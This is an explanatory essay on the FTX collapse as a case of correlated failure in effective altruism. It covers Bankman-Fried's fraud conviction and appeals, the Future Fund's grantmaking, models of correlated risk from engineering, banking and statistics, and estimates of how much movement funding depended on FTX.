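# The FTX Collapse as a Case of Correlated Failure in Effective Altruism

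## What FTX and its Future Fund were, and how they fell

FTX was an exchange where people bought and sold cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019 and ran it until November 2022, when its customers rushed to withdraw their money and the company could not pay them. A jury later convicted him of fraud. He was also one of the two largest donors to the effective altruism movement, which lost his funding all at once when FTX collapsed. Charities and researchers who had never held an account at FTX lost grants they were counting on.

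Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. It is a loose network of charities, grantmakers, student groups and online discussion, whose causes range from malaria nets to farmed animal welfare. Many people in it also hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In practice, longtermists mostly work on AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks. AI safety is technical and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

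Some effective altruists take a well-paid job and donate much of the income instead of doing this work themselves, a plan they call earning to give. Bankman-Fried became its most famous example. According to YesPress, in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026), he earned a physics degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traded at the Wall Street firm Jane Street, and then moved into cryptocurrency. In a November 2026 interview, which the German crypto news site BTC-ECHO reported in *Krypto-Comeback?*, he said that after prison he would like to earn money again in order to give it away.

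### Two companies and a foundation

Bankman-Fried's first company was Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency hedge fund that he started in 2017. It specialised in arbitrage, which means buying an asset in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. FTX followed two years later. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the federal appeal ruling in the criminal case, describes both companies using the trial evidence, which the law requires the court to view in the light most favourable to the prosecution after a conviction. By 2022 FTX's customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day. FTX was at one time the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange (Associated Press, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction*, 2026).

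The two firms were close from the start. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, a trader that is always ready to buy and sell so that other customers can find someone to trade with. In return, FTX gave Alameda a large line of credit and let it run a negative balance. Bankman-Fried stepped down as Alameda's chief executive in 2021, and Caroline Ellison later held the post. But he kept control of both companies and a substantial stake in each, which Parker records as undisputed.

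The giving went through the FTX Foundation, which launched the Future Fund, its longtermist grantmaker, in February 2022 to pay for ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to *Future Fund*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, five people ran the fund: Nick Beckstead, also chief executive of the FTX Foundation; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Avital Balwit; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found effective altruism. They planned to distribute at least $100 million, and potentially up to $1 billion, by the end of 2022.

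That is a very fast pace for five people in less than a year. Press accounts sometimes understated it. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, described a commitment of $1 billion at $100 million a year, which would have taken ten years to spend. The fund itself planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year.

### November 2022

Alameda was in trouble well before outsiders knew it. Interest rates rose, cryptocurrency prices crashed, and most of Alameda's assets were in cryptocurrency. Its net asset value (assets minus debts) was more than $40 billion at the end of 2021. By June 2022 it was about $10 billion, according to Parker. Lenders began to call in their loans, and Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' money.

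On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a report on Alameda's balance sheet. According to Reynolds, the balance sheet relied far too heavily on FTT, a token that FTX had issued. This was alarming because FTT had value only as long as people trusted FTX. If customers lost that trust, the token's price would fall, Alameda would become poorer, and whatever Alameda owed FTX would be harder to repay, giving customers more reason to distrust FTX.

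Customers began to withdraw, and within days the withdrawals had soared and eroded the value of Alameda's FTX-related tokens. Bankman-Fried posted on Twitter that FTX and its assets were "fine", then deleted the post. At trial he said that he had believed it when he wrote it, because Alameda's assets still exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, and that he deleted it when he learned that the surplus had shrunk to slightly above zero. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that FTX did not have enough assets to cover the withdrawals. Bankman-Fried says that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell represented both him and FTX, and that it went to federal prosecutors on 9 November without telling him.

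The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would likely fail to honour many grants it had committed. The fund depended on money from FTX and its owners, so it stopped operating when that money stopped. A foundation with its own endowment could have kept paying its grantees after its founder's company failed.

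The next day, 11 November, Bankman-Fried resigned and John Ray replaced him. FTX filed for bankruptcy the same day, nine days after the CoinDesk report, because it could not meet its customers' withdrawal requests.

### What happened to the customers' money

FTX had promised to keep customers' assets safe, not to invest them, and to return them on demand. A bank, by contrast, lends out deposits, and its depositors know it. Some FTX customers did agree to lend their assets to other traders on the platform, and the defence raised this on appeal. Parker answered that only some had opted in, and that nobody had agreed to a transfer to Alameda under false pretences.

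When some customers sent dollars to FTX, the money went into a bank account belonging to Alameda. Alameda could also take customers' money through the exchange itself. Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" for Alameda into FTX's code, which let it withdraw unlimited funds and gave it a $65 billion credit line. That is more than four times what all of FTX's customers together traded in a day. A market maker can reasonably expect some credit from an exchange, but a credit line this large gave Alameda access to everyone else's deposits, since anything it withdrew beyond its own funds had to come from theirs.

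Alameda and Bankman-Fried spent the money on loan repayments, investments unrelated to FTX, political donations and real estate. Parker does not list charitable grants among the uses, but once customer deposits had mixed with Alameda's own money, it was hard to be sure that any gift was free of them. The executives also hid what they were doing. Ellison testified that she sent a lender a false balance sheet on Bankman-Fried's instructions. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, said he had backdated revenue figures at Bankman-Fried's direction and had signed blank cheques that helped conceal where the political donations came from. Can Sun, the company's general counsel, described being asked to come up with legal justifications for the missing funds, and said Bankman-Fried was not at all surprised to hear that the facts did not support any.

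Witnesses gave different figures for Alameda's debt to FTX. Singh said Alameda borrowed $13 billion, while Bankman-Fried put the negative balance at $8 billion and said he first learned of it in October 2022. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that customers lost about $8 billion, investors in FTX lost $1.7 billion and lenders to Alameda lost $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press.

FTX was already short of customer money before the run began. If it had still held its customers' deposits, it could have repaid all of them, however fast the withdrawal requests came.

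### The criminal case

Prosecutors indicted Bankman-Fried in December 2022. He was tried on seven counts: two of wire fraud, two of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and one each of conspiracy to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. Ellison, Wang and Singh, who had worked with him for years, testified against him under cooperation agreements. Bankman-Fried also testified. He denied defrauding anyone and said his biggest mistake was running FTX without a dedicated risk management team.

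The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on every count in November 2023. In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Kaplan said at the hearing that Bankman-Fried had known his actions were wrong but had "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", as The Spokesman-Review reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*. Bankman-Fried becomes eligible for release in 2044.

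Bankman-Fried's attempts to undo the verdict have so far failed. In February 2026, acting as his own lawyer, he asked for a new trial, and Kaplan refused in April, according to White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*. On 12 June 2026 a three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. Parker, who wrote for the panel, called the evidence against him "conservatively stated, robust", and said that Bankman-Fried did not meaningfully contest most of it. He is also seeking a pardon from President Trump. The Senate unanimously passed a resolution against one in July, according to The Economist's *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts*.

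On 10 September he petitioned the US Supreme Court. The government's response was due on 16 November. In late October, the court's docket listed no date for deciding whether to take the case.

### The claim that FTX was solvent

Bankman-Fried has consistently claimed that FTX was solvent, meaning that it owned more than it owed. A solvent company can still be illiquid if it cannot turn its assets into cash quickly enough to pay people who demand their money. His petition, quoted by The Block in *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), describes FTX and Alameda as "temporarily illiquid" but says they always had enough assets to repay customers. Speaking from prison in October 2026, he told The Economist that FTX had suffered "a run on the bank", as margin businesses sometimes do, and that his real failure was letting hostile parties take control of the company.

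The claim is more plausible than it sounds. The bankrupt estate has paid customers with approved claims 105% of what FTX owed them, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). Some of Alameda's investments also did very well. On appeal, Bankman-Fried pointed to the $500 million he had put into the AI developer Anthropic, according to Courthouse News.

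The first of two difficulties is that the sums depend on the date and on whose prices one uses. The 105% is a share of each claim's dollar value on 11 November 2022, just after the crash, so a customer who had deposited bitcoin was repaid at that day's price and missed the later rise. Solvency depends on the same choices. By Bankman-Fried's own testimony, a $10 billion cushion had almost vanished within a short time, and part of Alameda's wealth was in tokens that lost their value when FTX's customers asked for their money. It seems possible that the two companies together owned more than they owed on some days in 2022, but that would have been little use to a customer trying to withdraw in the second week of November.

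The second difficulty, which decided the case, is that solvency is not a defense to this kind of fraud. Someone who takes his employer's money to gamble with has still taken it, even if he wins. Kaplan ruled before the trial that it was immaterial whether Bankman-Fried meant to repay, and he excluded evidence of what the investments were later worth. In 2025 the Supreme Court took the same view in *Kousisis v. United States*, holding that a person commits federal fraud by using a material falsehood to get someone to hand over money, whether or not he wants the victim to end up poorer. Parker wrote that under this rule, the fraud on FTX's customers was complete as soon as their money went to Alameda. The courts therefore never had to decide whether FTX was solvent.

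The petition's remaining argument is that, if losses are irrelevant, it was unfair to let prosecutors suggest to the jury that customers had lost billions for good when the defence was not allowed to show that they would get the money back. This is a better argument than the solvency claim. Parker was willing to assume that the prosecutors had gone too far, but found that it made no difference because the other evidence was so strong. If the Supreme Court disagreed, it might change what a jury may hear about losses, but the testimony about where the deposits went would stand.

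Kaplan counted customers, investors and lenders as the fraud's direct victims, and a handful of senior executives testified to carrying it out. The fraud also harmed many effective altruists who depended on the Future Fund, though they belonged to neither group. Some in the movement had heard complaints about how Bankman-Fried ran Alameda in its first year, but even the fund's staff wrote on the day they resigned that they were following the news online. Their grantees, who worked on problems such as pandemics or AI safety, were a further step away from the exchange.

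## What correlated failure means and how to measure it

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each had its own independent cause. Charities usually lose grants for reasons of their own, such as a project going badly or a grantmaker changing its mind. In a group of a hundred charities facing only such risks, a few will lose their funding in most years and the rest will carry on. The Future Fund's grantees, however, all lost the same donor in the same week, whether or not their own work was going well.

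Failures can coincide by chance, so the definition includes a comparison with independent causes. Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of losing their funding this year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both lose it is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the real chance is 4%, the failures are correlated. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, written ρ (rho). For two projects with the same risk, ρ is the amount by which the chance of both failing exceeds the independent figure, divided by the largest possible excess. Here the excess is 3 percentage points, and the largest possible is 9, because the chance that both fail cannot exceed the 10% chance that each one does. So ρ is one third. It is 0 for independent projects and 1 for projects that always fail together.

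### Common causes, contagion and similar choices

Failures can be correlated through a common cause, a single event that directly harms many members of a group, such as the failure of a donor they share. They can also spread by contagion, where harm passes from one member to the next. For example, grantees who have lost their donor apply to the remaining funders and crowd out projects that were never in trouble. Members who have no dealings with each other may also make similar choices for similar reasons, which exposes them to the same risk.

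Economists who study banks use nearly the same categories. *The Concept of Systemic Risk* (2009), a survey by the European Central Bank, found no commonly accepted definition of systemic risk but distinguished three forms of it. The first is contagion, as when one bank's failure brings down another that had seemed solvent. The second is an outside shock, such as a recession, that hits many banks at once. The third is the unravelling of imbalances that have built up over time, as in a lending boom. Herding is one reason these imbalances build up. An investor who cannot tell which investments are best may sensibly copy others who seem to know, and a fund manager whose pay depends on keeping up with the market has a reason to hold what everyone else holds.

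One event can fit several of these descriptions. The fall of FTX spread from the exchange to its foundation and then to the grantees, which looks like contagion. From the grantees' side it was a common cause, since they all lost the same donor. If many of them had accepted the money because people they respected had done so, similar choices had exposed them to that common cause. The ECB survey also describes how these forms combine when a bank already weakened by a recession becomes more vulnerable to another bank's failure.

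Dependence on a shared donor, contagion and similar choices are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A second donor protects a project if the first fails, though much less so if both made their fortunes in the same market. Cash reserves help against contagion, since a project with a year's money in the bank does not have to compete for emergency grants next month. Similar choices are harder to remedy, because a group whose members all judge donors in the same way may add a second donor with the same weakness as the first.

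### Backup pumps and the beta factor

Engineers ran into common causes when they tried to make machinery safe by adding backups. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together one time in a million. But a single cause can disable both, such as a defect from the factory that made them or bad servicing by the same technician. Safety assessments of nuclear plants have found that common causes are the main reason systems with backups become unavailable.

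The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into a share β, from causes that disable all the components at once, and a share 1 − β, from causes that affect only that component. If β is 10%, a shared cause disables both pumps one time in 10,000. Separate failures of both pumps add a little less than one in a million. The total is about a hundred times the estimate that assumed independence, even though 90% of each pump's failures are still independent.

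A third identical pump hardly helps. Three separate failures at once become extremely unlikely, but the shared cause still disables all three pumps one time in 10,000. A pump with a different design and maintenance crew would help more.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every component or none. In a real plant, it might disable two pumps out of three. According to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), risk studies for US nuclear plants therefore mostly use the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, which have separate parameters for the different numbers of components that fail together. A careful study of charities would need something similar, because a grantee that got a fifth of its budget from a failed donor is in a very different position from one that got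 all of it. The beta factor is still good enough for seeing the size of the problem.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

Unlike pumps, banks choose what they are exposed to, and a choice that makes each bank safer can make the whole group more likely to fail together. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, an Oxford zoologist who had studied the stability of food webs, illustrates this with a simple model. There are N banks and N kinds of asset whose values move independently. Each asset has a small probability ε of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail.

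If every bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε, and all of them fail with probability ε^N. Now let every bank hold an equal slice of every asset. The banks are then identical, so either all of them fail or none does, and Haldane and May give the probability as N^N ε^N / N!. With two banks and an ε of 10%, the numbers are easy to follow:

- When the banks hold different assets, each has a 10% chance of failing and there is a 1% chance that both fail.
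- When the banks hold the same mixture, each has a 2% chance of failing, and since they fail together, there is also a 2% chance that both fail.

The 2% is exact if each asset is equally likely to keep any fraction of its value, from none to all, and a bank fails when its holdings keep less than a tenth of their value. Diversifying cuts each bank's chance of failing to a fifth but doubles the chance that both fail. With five banks, diversifying makes the chance that all of them fail 26 times as large.

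If the two banks hold different assets, there is an 18% chance that exactly one fails. If they hold the same mixture, that can't happen, but the chance that both fail is one percentage point higher. The shared mixture therefore does more harm only if losing both banks is more than 18 times as bad as losing one. That seems unlikely for two small banks but plausible for a country's whole banking system, because an economy can usually cope with an isolated failure but may struggle badly when many banks fail at once.

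Nicholas Beale and colleagues studied this conflict between the safety of each bank and the safety of the system. According to Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011), Beale proposed that regulators base each bank's capital requirement on how much its investment strategy adds to the risk of the system. Banks would then have a reason to invest differently from one another, without a central authority assigning each one a market. He also warned that more uniform global rules could make the next crash much worse. Andrew Sheng, an adviser to China's banking regulator, summed up their finding as "individual bank-risk diversification does not add up to system diversification".

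Without a rule of this kind, banks will probably become too similar. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* lists herding among the reasons. A bank that copies the others makes joint failure more likely for everyone, but it bears only part of the resulting losses and so has little reason to take them into account. It may even gain by copying, since governments are more likely to rescue many failing banks than one. A charity deciding whether to accept a grant from a popular donor also has little reason to consider the shared risk. It can see what the grant does for its own budget, but no one accounts for the small increase in everyone's dependence on that donor.

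In the same banking models, contagion can weaken or strengthen as it spreads. In Haldane and May's account, when a bank fails, its creditors share the loss on what they lent it. If there are ten creditors, each takes about a tenth, so the next round of damage is much weaker, and a bank with enough capital survives it. Falling asset prices have the opposite effect, because each failing bank sells what it holds, which lowers the price for every other bank with the same assets, and the shock grows as more banks fail. Lenders who panic and hoard their cash also spread trouble without weakening it.

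Most charities do not lend each other much money, so the first kind of contagion probably matters little to them. Competition for the remaining funders is closer to the second kind, because each project that loses its grant and applies elsewhere makes it harder for the next one to replace its own.

### A hundred projects

Suppose that 100 projects each have a 10% chance of losing their funding in a given year. On average, 10 will lose it, however the risks are connected. But the connections affect how far the number is likely to be from 10, including the chance that many projects lose their funding at once.

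If 100 projects each have an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the average number of failures is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, so there will usually be between about 7 and 13 failures. The chance of 30 or more is roughly one in 40 million. If all 100 projects instead depend entirely on one donor who has a 10% chance of collapsing that year, the average is still 10, but the actual number of failures will be either 0, with 90% probability, or 100.

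Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance of a shared shock that makes every project fail, and that without the shock each project has an independent risk of about 5.3%. Each project's total risk is then 5% plus 5.3% of the remaining 95%, or 10% again. Half of that risk comes from the shared shock, so the engineers' β is one half.

| | Independent risks | Shared shock plus separate risks | One donor for all |
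|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | about 21 | 30 |
| Chance of 30 or more failures | about 1 in 40 million | 5% | 10% |
| Correlation between two projects (ρ) | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Effective number of independent bets | 100 | 2.1 | 1 |

The mixed case is much closer to the single donor than to independence, although half of each project's risk is its own. It is also hard to recognise from experience, because in a year without the shock about 5 projects fail, apparently for unrelated reasons. If the same risks recur every year, there is a 60% chance that ten years pass without a shared shock. Someone who had watched those ten years would put each project's risk at about 5%, half the true figure, and would see no sign that the projects could fail together.

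### The effective number of independent bets

The last row of the table comes from a formula that turns a correlated group into an equivalent number of independent members. Let v be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the outcome for one project. The average outcome of N independent projects has a variance of v/N, which is why large groups are more predictable than small ones. If every pair of projects has the correlation ρ, the variance of the average is v[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets this equal to v/N_eff, the variance of a smaller independent group, and solves for its size:

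N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 100 projects and a ρ of 0.3, N_eff is about 3.3, so their average has about the same variance as the average of three independent projects.

The expression in the square brackets is much older than this use. Survey statisticians call it the design effect and credit it to Leslie Kish. Interviewing ten people on one street gives less information about a city than interviewing ten from different districts, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. The design effect measures how much information is lost. Kish proposed his formula on intuitive grounds. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) later derived it from a statistical model in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* and found that it can serve as a cautious estimate of the true effect.

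A movement could multiply its organisations by ten and get almost no additional protection if the new ones were as closely tied to the rest as the old ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives 1/ρ as the upper limit on N_eff when all pairs are equally correlated, however large N becomes. When ρ is 0.3, the limit is 3.33. Ten projects then count as 2.7 independent ones, a hundred as 3.26, and a thousand as 3.33.

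The same formula applies to opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller set of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models that judged the same thousand items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Correlation usually shows up in extreme outcomes like these, which averages would have hidden.

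N_eff has a weakness that matters for funding. It depends only on the correlation between pairs, and very different risks can have the same correlation. *The Phases of Hierarchy* makes this point about majority votes, where a group can go on gaining accuracy as it grows even though its effective number has stopped rising. The hundred projects can show it too. Keep each project's risk at 10% and ρ at 0.3, and compare two arrangements:

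- With a probability of 30%, all the projects share a single fate for the year, and otherwise their risks are independent. There is a 3% chance that every project fails.
- One year in five is bad, and each project then has a 43% chance of failing. In the other years the chance is just under 2%. A bad year takes out about 43 projects, and a total loss practically never happens.

Both have an N_eff of 3.3, yet a movement that could rebuild from 57 surviving projects but not from none should strongly prefer the second. N_eff is useful as a warning that a group is less diversified than it looks, but anyone planning for the worst year also needs to know how many projects would survive it.

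### The effective number of funders

Correlations between projects are hard to estimate, since mass failures are rare. Funding shares are often easier to find. The effective number of funders is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, and it tells how many equal-sized funders would give the same concentration. Two funders with half the money each have squared shares of 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5, so the effective number is 2. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, it is 2.2. If one funder provides 90% and ten others provide 1% each, the effective number is only 1.2, although a list of donors would have eleven names on it. (The sum of squared shares is the index that competition economists use to measure how concentrated a market is.)

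If donors fail independently, each with the same chance p, the variance of the share of money lost is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared funding shares. This is the same variance that equal, independent donors would produce if their number were the effective number from the previous formula.

That result holds only if the donors are independent. Two equal donors whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.3 independent donors, and two whose wealth would vanish in the same crash count as barely more than one. The effective number also describes the group's money as a whole, not each project's funding. Ten equal donors give an effective number of 10 even if each project gets its entire budget from one of them, in which case the other nine don't make that project's funding any safer.

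If every project spread its budget equally over all ten donors, the projects would resemble Haldane and May's identical banks, but each would be much less likely to close. Suppose each donor independently has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and a project closes if it loses more than half its budget. A project with one donor has a 10% chance of closing that year. If all the projects spread their budgets equally, they close only when six or more donors fail in the same year, which has a probability of about one in 6,800. They would then all close together, and this is far more likely than all of them closing when each relies on a different donor, but it would be strange to turn down the protection for that reason.

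### Why correlation matters when the average loss is the same

Losing 10 projects in one year of a decade often does more harm than losing them one by one over the decade, because the surviving projects do much of the repair work and can only do so much at a time. The timing wouldn't matter if each loss did the same harm however many others happened alongside it.

Suppose another funder can take over up to 15 abandoned projects a year. If the risks are independent, more than 15 projects need help in only about 4% of years, and an average of about 0.08 projects a year close permanently. If all 100 projects share one donor, none need help in 90% of years. In the other 10%, all 100 need help, the other funder takes over 15, and 85 close, for an average of 8.5 closures a year. An average of 10 projects a year lose their original funding in both cases, but about a hundred times as many close permanently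 when they share a donor. In the mixed case, with its 5% shared shock, an average of slightly more than 4 projects close each year.

Things other than money can limit repair. A researcher whose project closes can often find a job at another one, but not if the others are laying people off in the same month. When a training programme shuts, similar programmes can take its students unless they have lost the same donor. Knowledge may be the hardest to restore. The ECB survey describes how a failed bank's specific knowledge of its borrowers disappears with it, which is partly why its loans are worth less to anyone else. A half-finished research project may be similar, because if everyone who remembers why the team made its choices has left the field, a new grant two years later will not bring back all of that knowledge.

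This reasoning fails in some cases. If a hundred projects each hand out malaria nets in a different district, and no district could make up for another's shortage, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of projects that stop. Correlation then makes yearly results more variable but doesn't increase the average harm by much.

Correlation can even help when one failure is enough to ruin a whole project. Suppose it has 100 essential parts. If each has an independent 10% risk of failing, the chance that all 100 survive is about 1 in 38,000. If they instead share a single 10% risk, the collapse of their common donor, the chance is 90%. A sudden mass failure may also attract help that a single closure would not. VoxEU attributes this hope to banks that crowd into the same risks.

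The comparison also assumes that the average loss is the same, but a large new donor can change that. Suppose the donor would fund 200 projects, with a 10% chance of collapsing and ending all of them, while a group of smaller, independent donors could fund only 100 projects, each with the same 10% risk. On average, 180 projects would survive with the large donor and 90 with the smaller ones. A movement could reasonably take the large donor's money on those terms, especially if it kept some people and savings separate so that it could start again after a collapse.

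## How much of the community's money came from one source

Nobody has exact funding shares for effective altruism in 2022. The Future Fund's giving is the best-documented part, because the fund published a detailed update in June, about four months after it launched (FTX Future Fund, 2022). By then it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, more than its $100 million minimum for the year.

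### Where the Future Fund's money went

The largest amount, $34 million, went to effective altruism. About $14 million of staff-led funding went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Work on pandemics and on recovery from other catastrophes received $30 million, and work on AI $20 million. The rest went to smaller areas such as economic growth, forecasting and relations between great powers.

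AI accounted for about 15% of the money but 29% of the grants (76 of 262). Most of those grants were small, and 60 of them came through regrantors, outside individuals the fund had given budgets to. The fund found its other grants through an open call for applications and through its own staff.

| | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
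| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

(The fund rounded these amounts, so they do not add up exactly.)

The average AI grant from a regrantor was about $180,000, but a typical one was probably smaller. One regrant of $5 million went to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. If the fund counted it under AI, the other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000. More than 20 regrants of $3,000 to $20,000 paid for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mainly in AI safety.

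Across all areas, 41 grants of $500,000 or more made up about 83% of the money, while the 119 grants below $50,000 made up less than 2%. Three recipients got about 30%: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy ($15 million) and the vaccine company HelixNano ($10 million). Exposure measured in dollars therefore mostly reflects a few dozen organisations. Counting grants gives more weight to individuals, for whom a small grant might be a year's salary, and makes AI safety look about twice as exposed.

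The small recipients may also have had fewer alternatives. The fund's staff had expected that the best staff-led grants would mostly have been funded anyway, and they said their experience was consistent with this. Most regrants, by contrast, went to projects the fund would not have known about by default.

The 15% figure for AI is a little uncertain. The fund listed its $15 million for Longview under "Other", and Longview may have passed some of it on to AI projects. The figure also leaves out Bankman-Fried's stake in Anthropic, which was an investment, not a grant.

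### Over a hundred regrantors and one payer

The regranting programme began as a pilot with 20 people in late February 2022 and grew to more than 100 in early April. Each regrantor had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most towards the lower end. More than 50 other people had no budgets but could recommend grants through a short form.

A regrantor who found a promising person or project sent a recommendation to the Future Fund. The fund's staff screened it, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund then paid the grant. It also paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of that pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had helped start. Regrantors who spent their whole budget well could get more money to grant.

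The programme could make grants very quickly. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a Berkeley law student who needed to answer a job offer from a law firm. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, when a traditional foundation would probably have taken months, and the student went into biosecurity instead.

Some regrantors were very active, but more than half had made no grants by June. The fund had set aside over $100 million for the trial, and regrantors had used about $31 million of it.

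The fund liked regranting partly because it compensated for the staff's blind spots and brought in a wider range of views. This diversified the decisions about what to fund, since a hundred people are less likely than five to overlook the same good project. But all the money still came from one source, so the programme's effective number of funders was 1, and every unspent budget became worthless on the same day.

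The fund's open call drew over 1,700 applications, of which it accepted 69, but it did not bring in many new people. The fund had hoped to attract founders from neighbouring fields, but most of the applications it found interesting came from people already working in its areas or already in effective altruism. So the money mostly went back into the community, whose other projects also depended on that money.

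### Money announced, committed and paid

By 1 September 2022 the Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million, according to Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. This is the best late figure for the fund's commitments. Other totals vary because people counted different things:

- The $100 million to $1 billion for 2022 was a plan, and the $100 million for regrantors was a budget within it. Neither was money that a particular grantee could expect.
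- Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) gave $190 million as the donations of the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits together. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) credited over $190 million to the Future Fund alone, which looks like a mix-up.
- The EA Forum page on the fund puts its lifetime grants at around $100 million, less than the fund itself had reported by June.

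Even $160 million is probably well above what grantees received, because when the team resigned, it expected many commitments to go unpaid. Large grants are often paid in instalments. Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family foundation, granted $5 million to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and paid the first instalment in February 2022. It put the others, due in April 2023 and April 2024, on hold.

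Some pledges never became grants. The Future Fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research site, but Kahn reports that the site's trustees turned the money down after checking the donor. A list of pledges would make Our World in Data look heavily exposed to FTX, even though it had received nothing.

### Three widely repeated estimates

After the collapse, effective altruists often repeated three figures that had begun as rough guesses: that FTX wealth had been about 35% of the funding available to the movement, that two donors had supplied about 85%, and that FTX would have made 28% to 40% of longtermist grants in 2022.

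The first two probably come from a table in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), an article by a charity that gives career advice. It estimated how much wealth people had committed to effective altruism as of July 2021, and arrived at $46.1 billion:

- $22.5 billion belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give mainly through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. This was 90% of what Forbes thought Moskovitz was worth.
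- $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX and Alameda, most of it to Bankman-Fried. A funding round that month had just added nearly $8 billion to his estimated fortune.
- All other donors together had $7.1 billion.

FTX held 36% of the total wealth, and the two largest shares made up 85%. But wealth on paper can be very different from donations. In 2021 the FTX founders were giving only millions of dollars a year. An estimate from early 2020 put the whole movement's spending at about $420 million a year, 60% of it through Open Philanthropy. FTX was therefore providing perhaps 1 or 2% of the grants.

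80,000 Hours called its figures "extremely rough", said the total could easily be off by $10 billion, and warned that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a crash. The founders also could not have sold much of their stake without driving down the price. If the whole $10 billion error were in FTX's part, FTX's share could have been from 18% to 47%. The 35% figure is a fair summary of what people in the movement believed in mid-2021, but it is poor evidence of how much money they could count on.

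The third estimate is of FTX's share of grants. Lindmark made it in *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* in March 2022, while his organisation was applying to the fund, and warned that it contained "lots of napkin math". He assumed that FTX would give $100 million that year, Open Philanthropy would give $200 million to longtermist work, and everyone else would give about $54 million, which made FTX's share 28%. If Open Philanthropy stayed at its existing level of about $100 million, FTX's share would be 39%. By November, Inside Philanthropy was reporting "as much as 40%" as the general expectation, without mentioning the lower figure.

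A reader pointed out at the time that Lindmark's $100 million was the fund's stated minimum. Grants recorded by late summer suggest that the top of his range was closer to the truth. *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grant records, found $139.5 million in longtermist grants so far that year, with $97 million from FTX and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. That would make FTX's share 70%, which is too high because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants months after making them and the total leaves out other donors.

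In earlier years about 49% of recorded grants dated from January to June, so Open Philanthropy's corrected full-year figure might be about $87 million. Adding Lindmark's $54 million for everyone else brings FTX's share down to 41%. That share still leaves out whatever the fund committed after June and the $34 million for effective altruism itself, much of which supported the same people. FTX probably accounted for at least 40% of new longtermist commitments in 2022, and perhaps about half.

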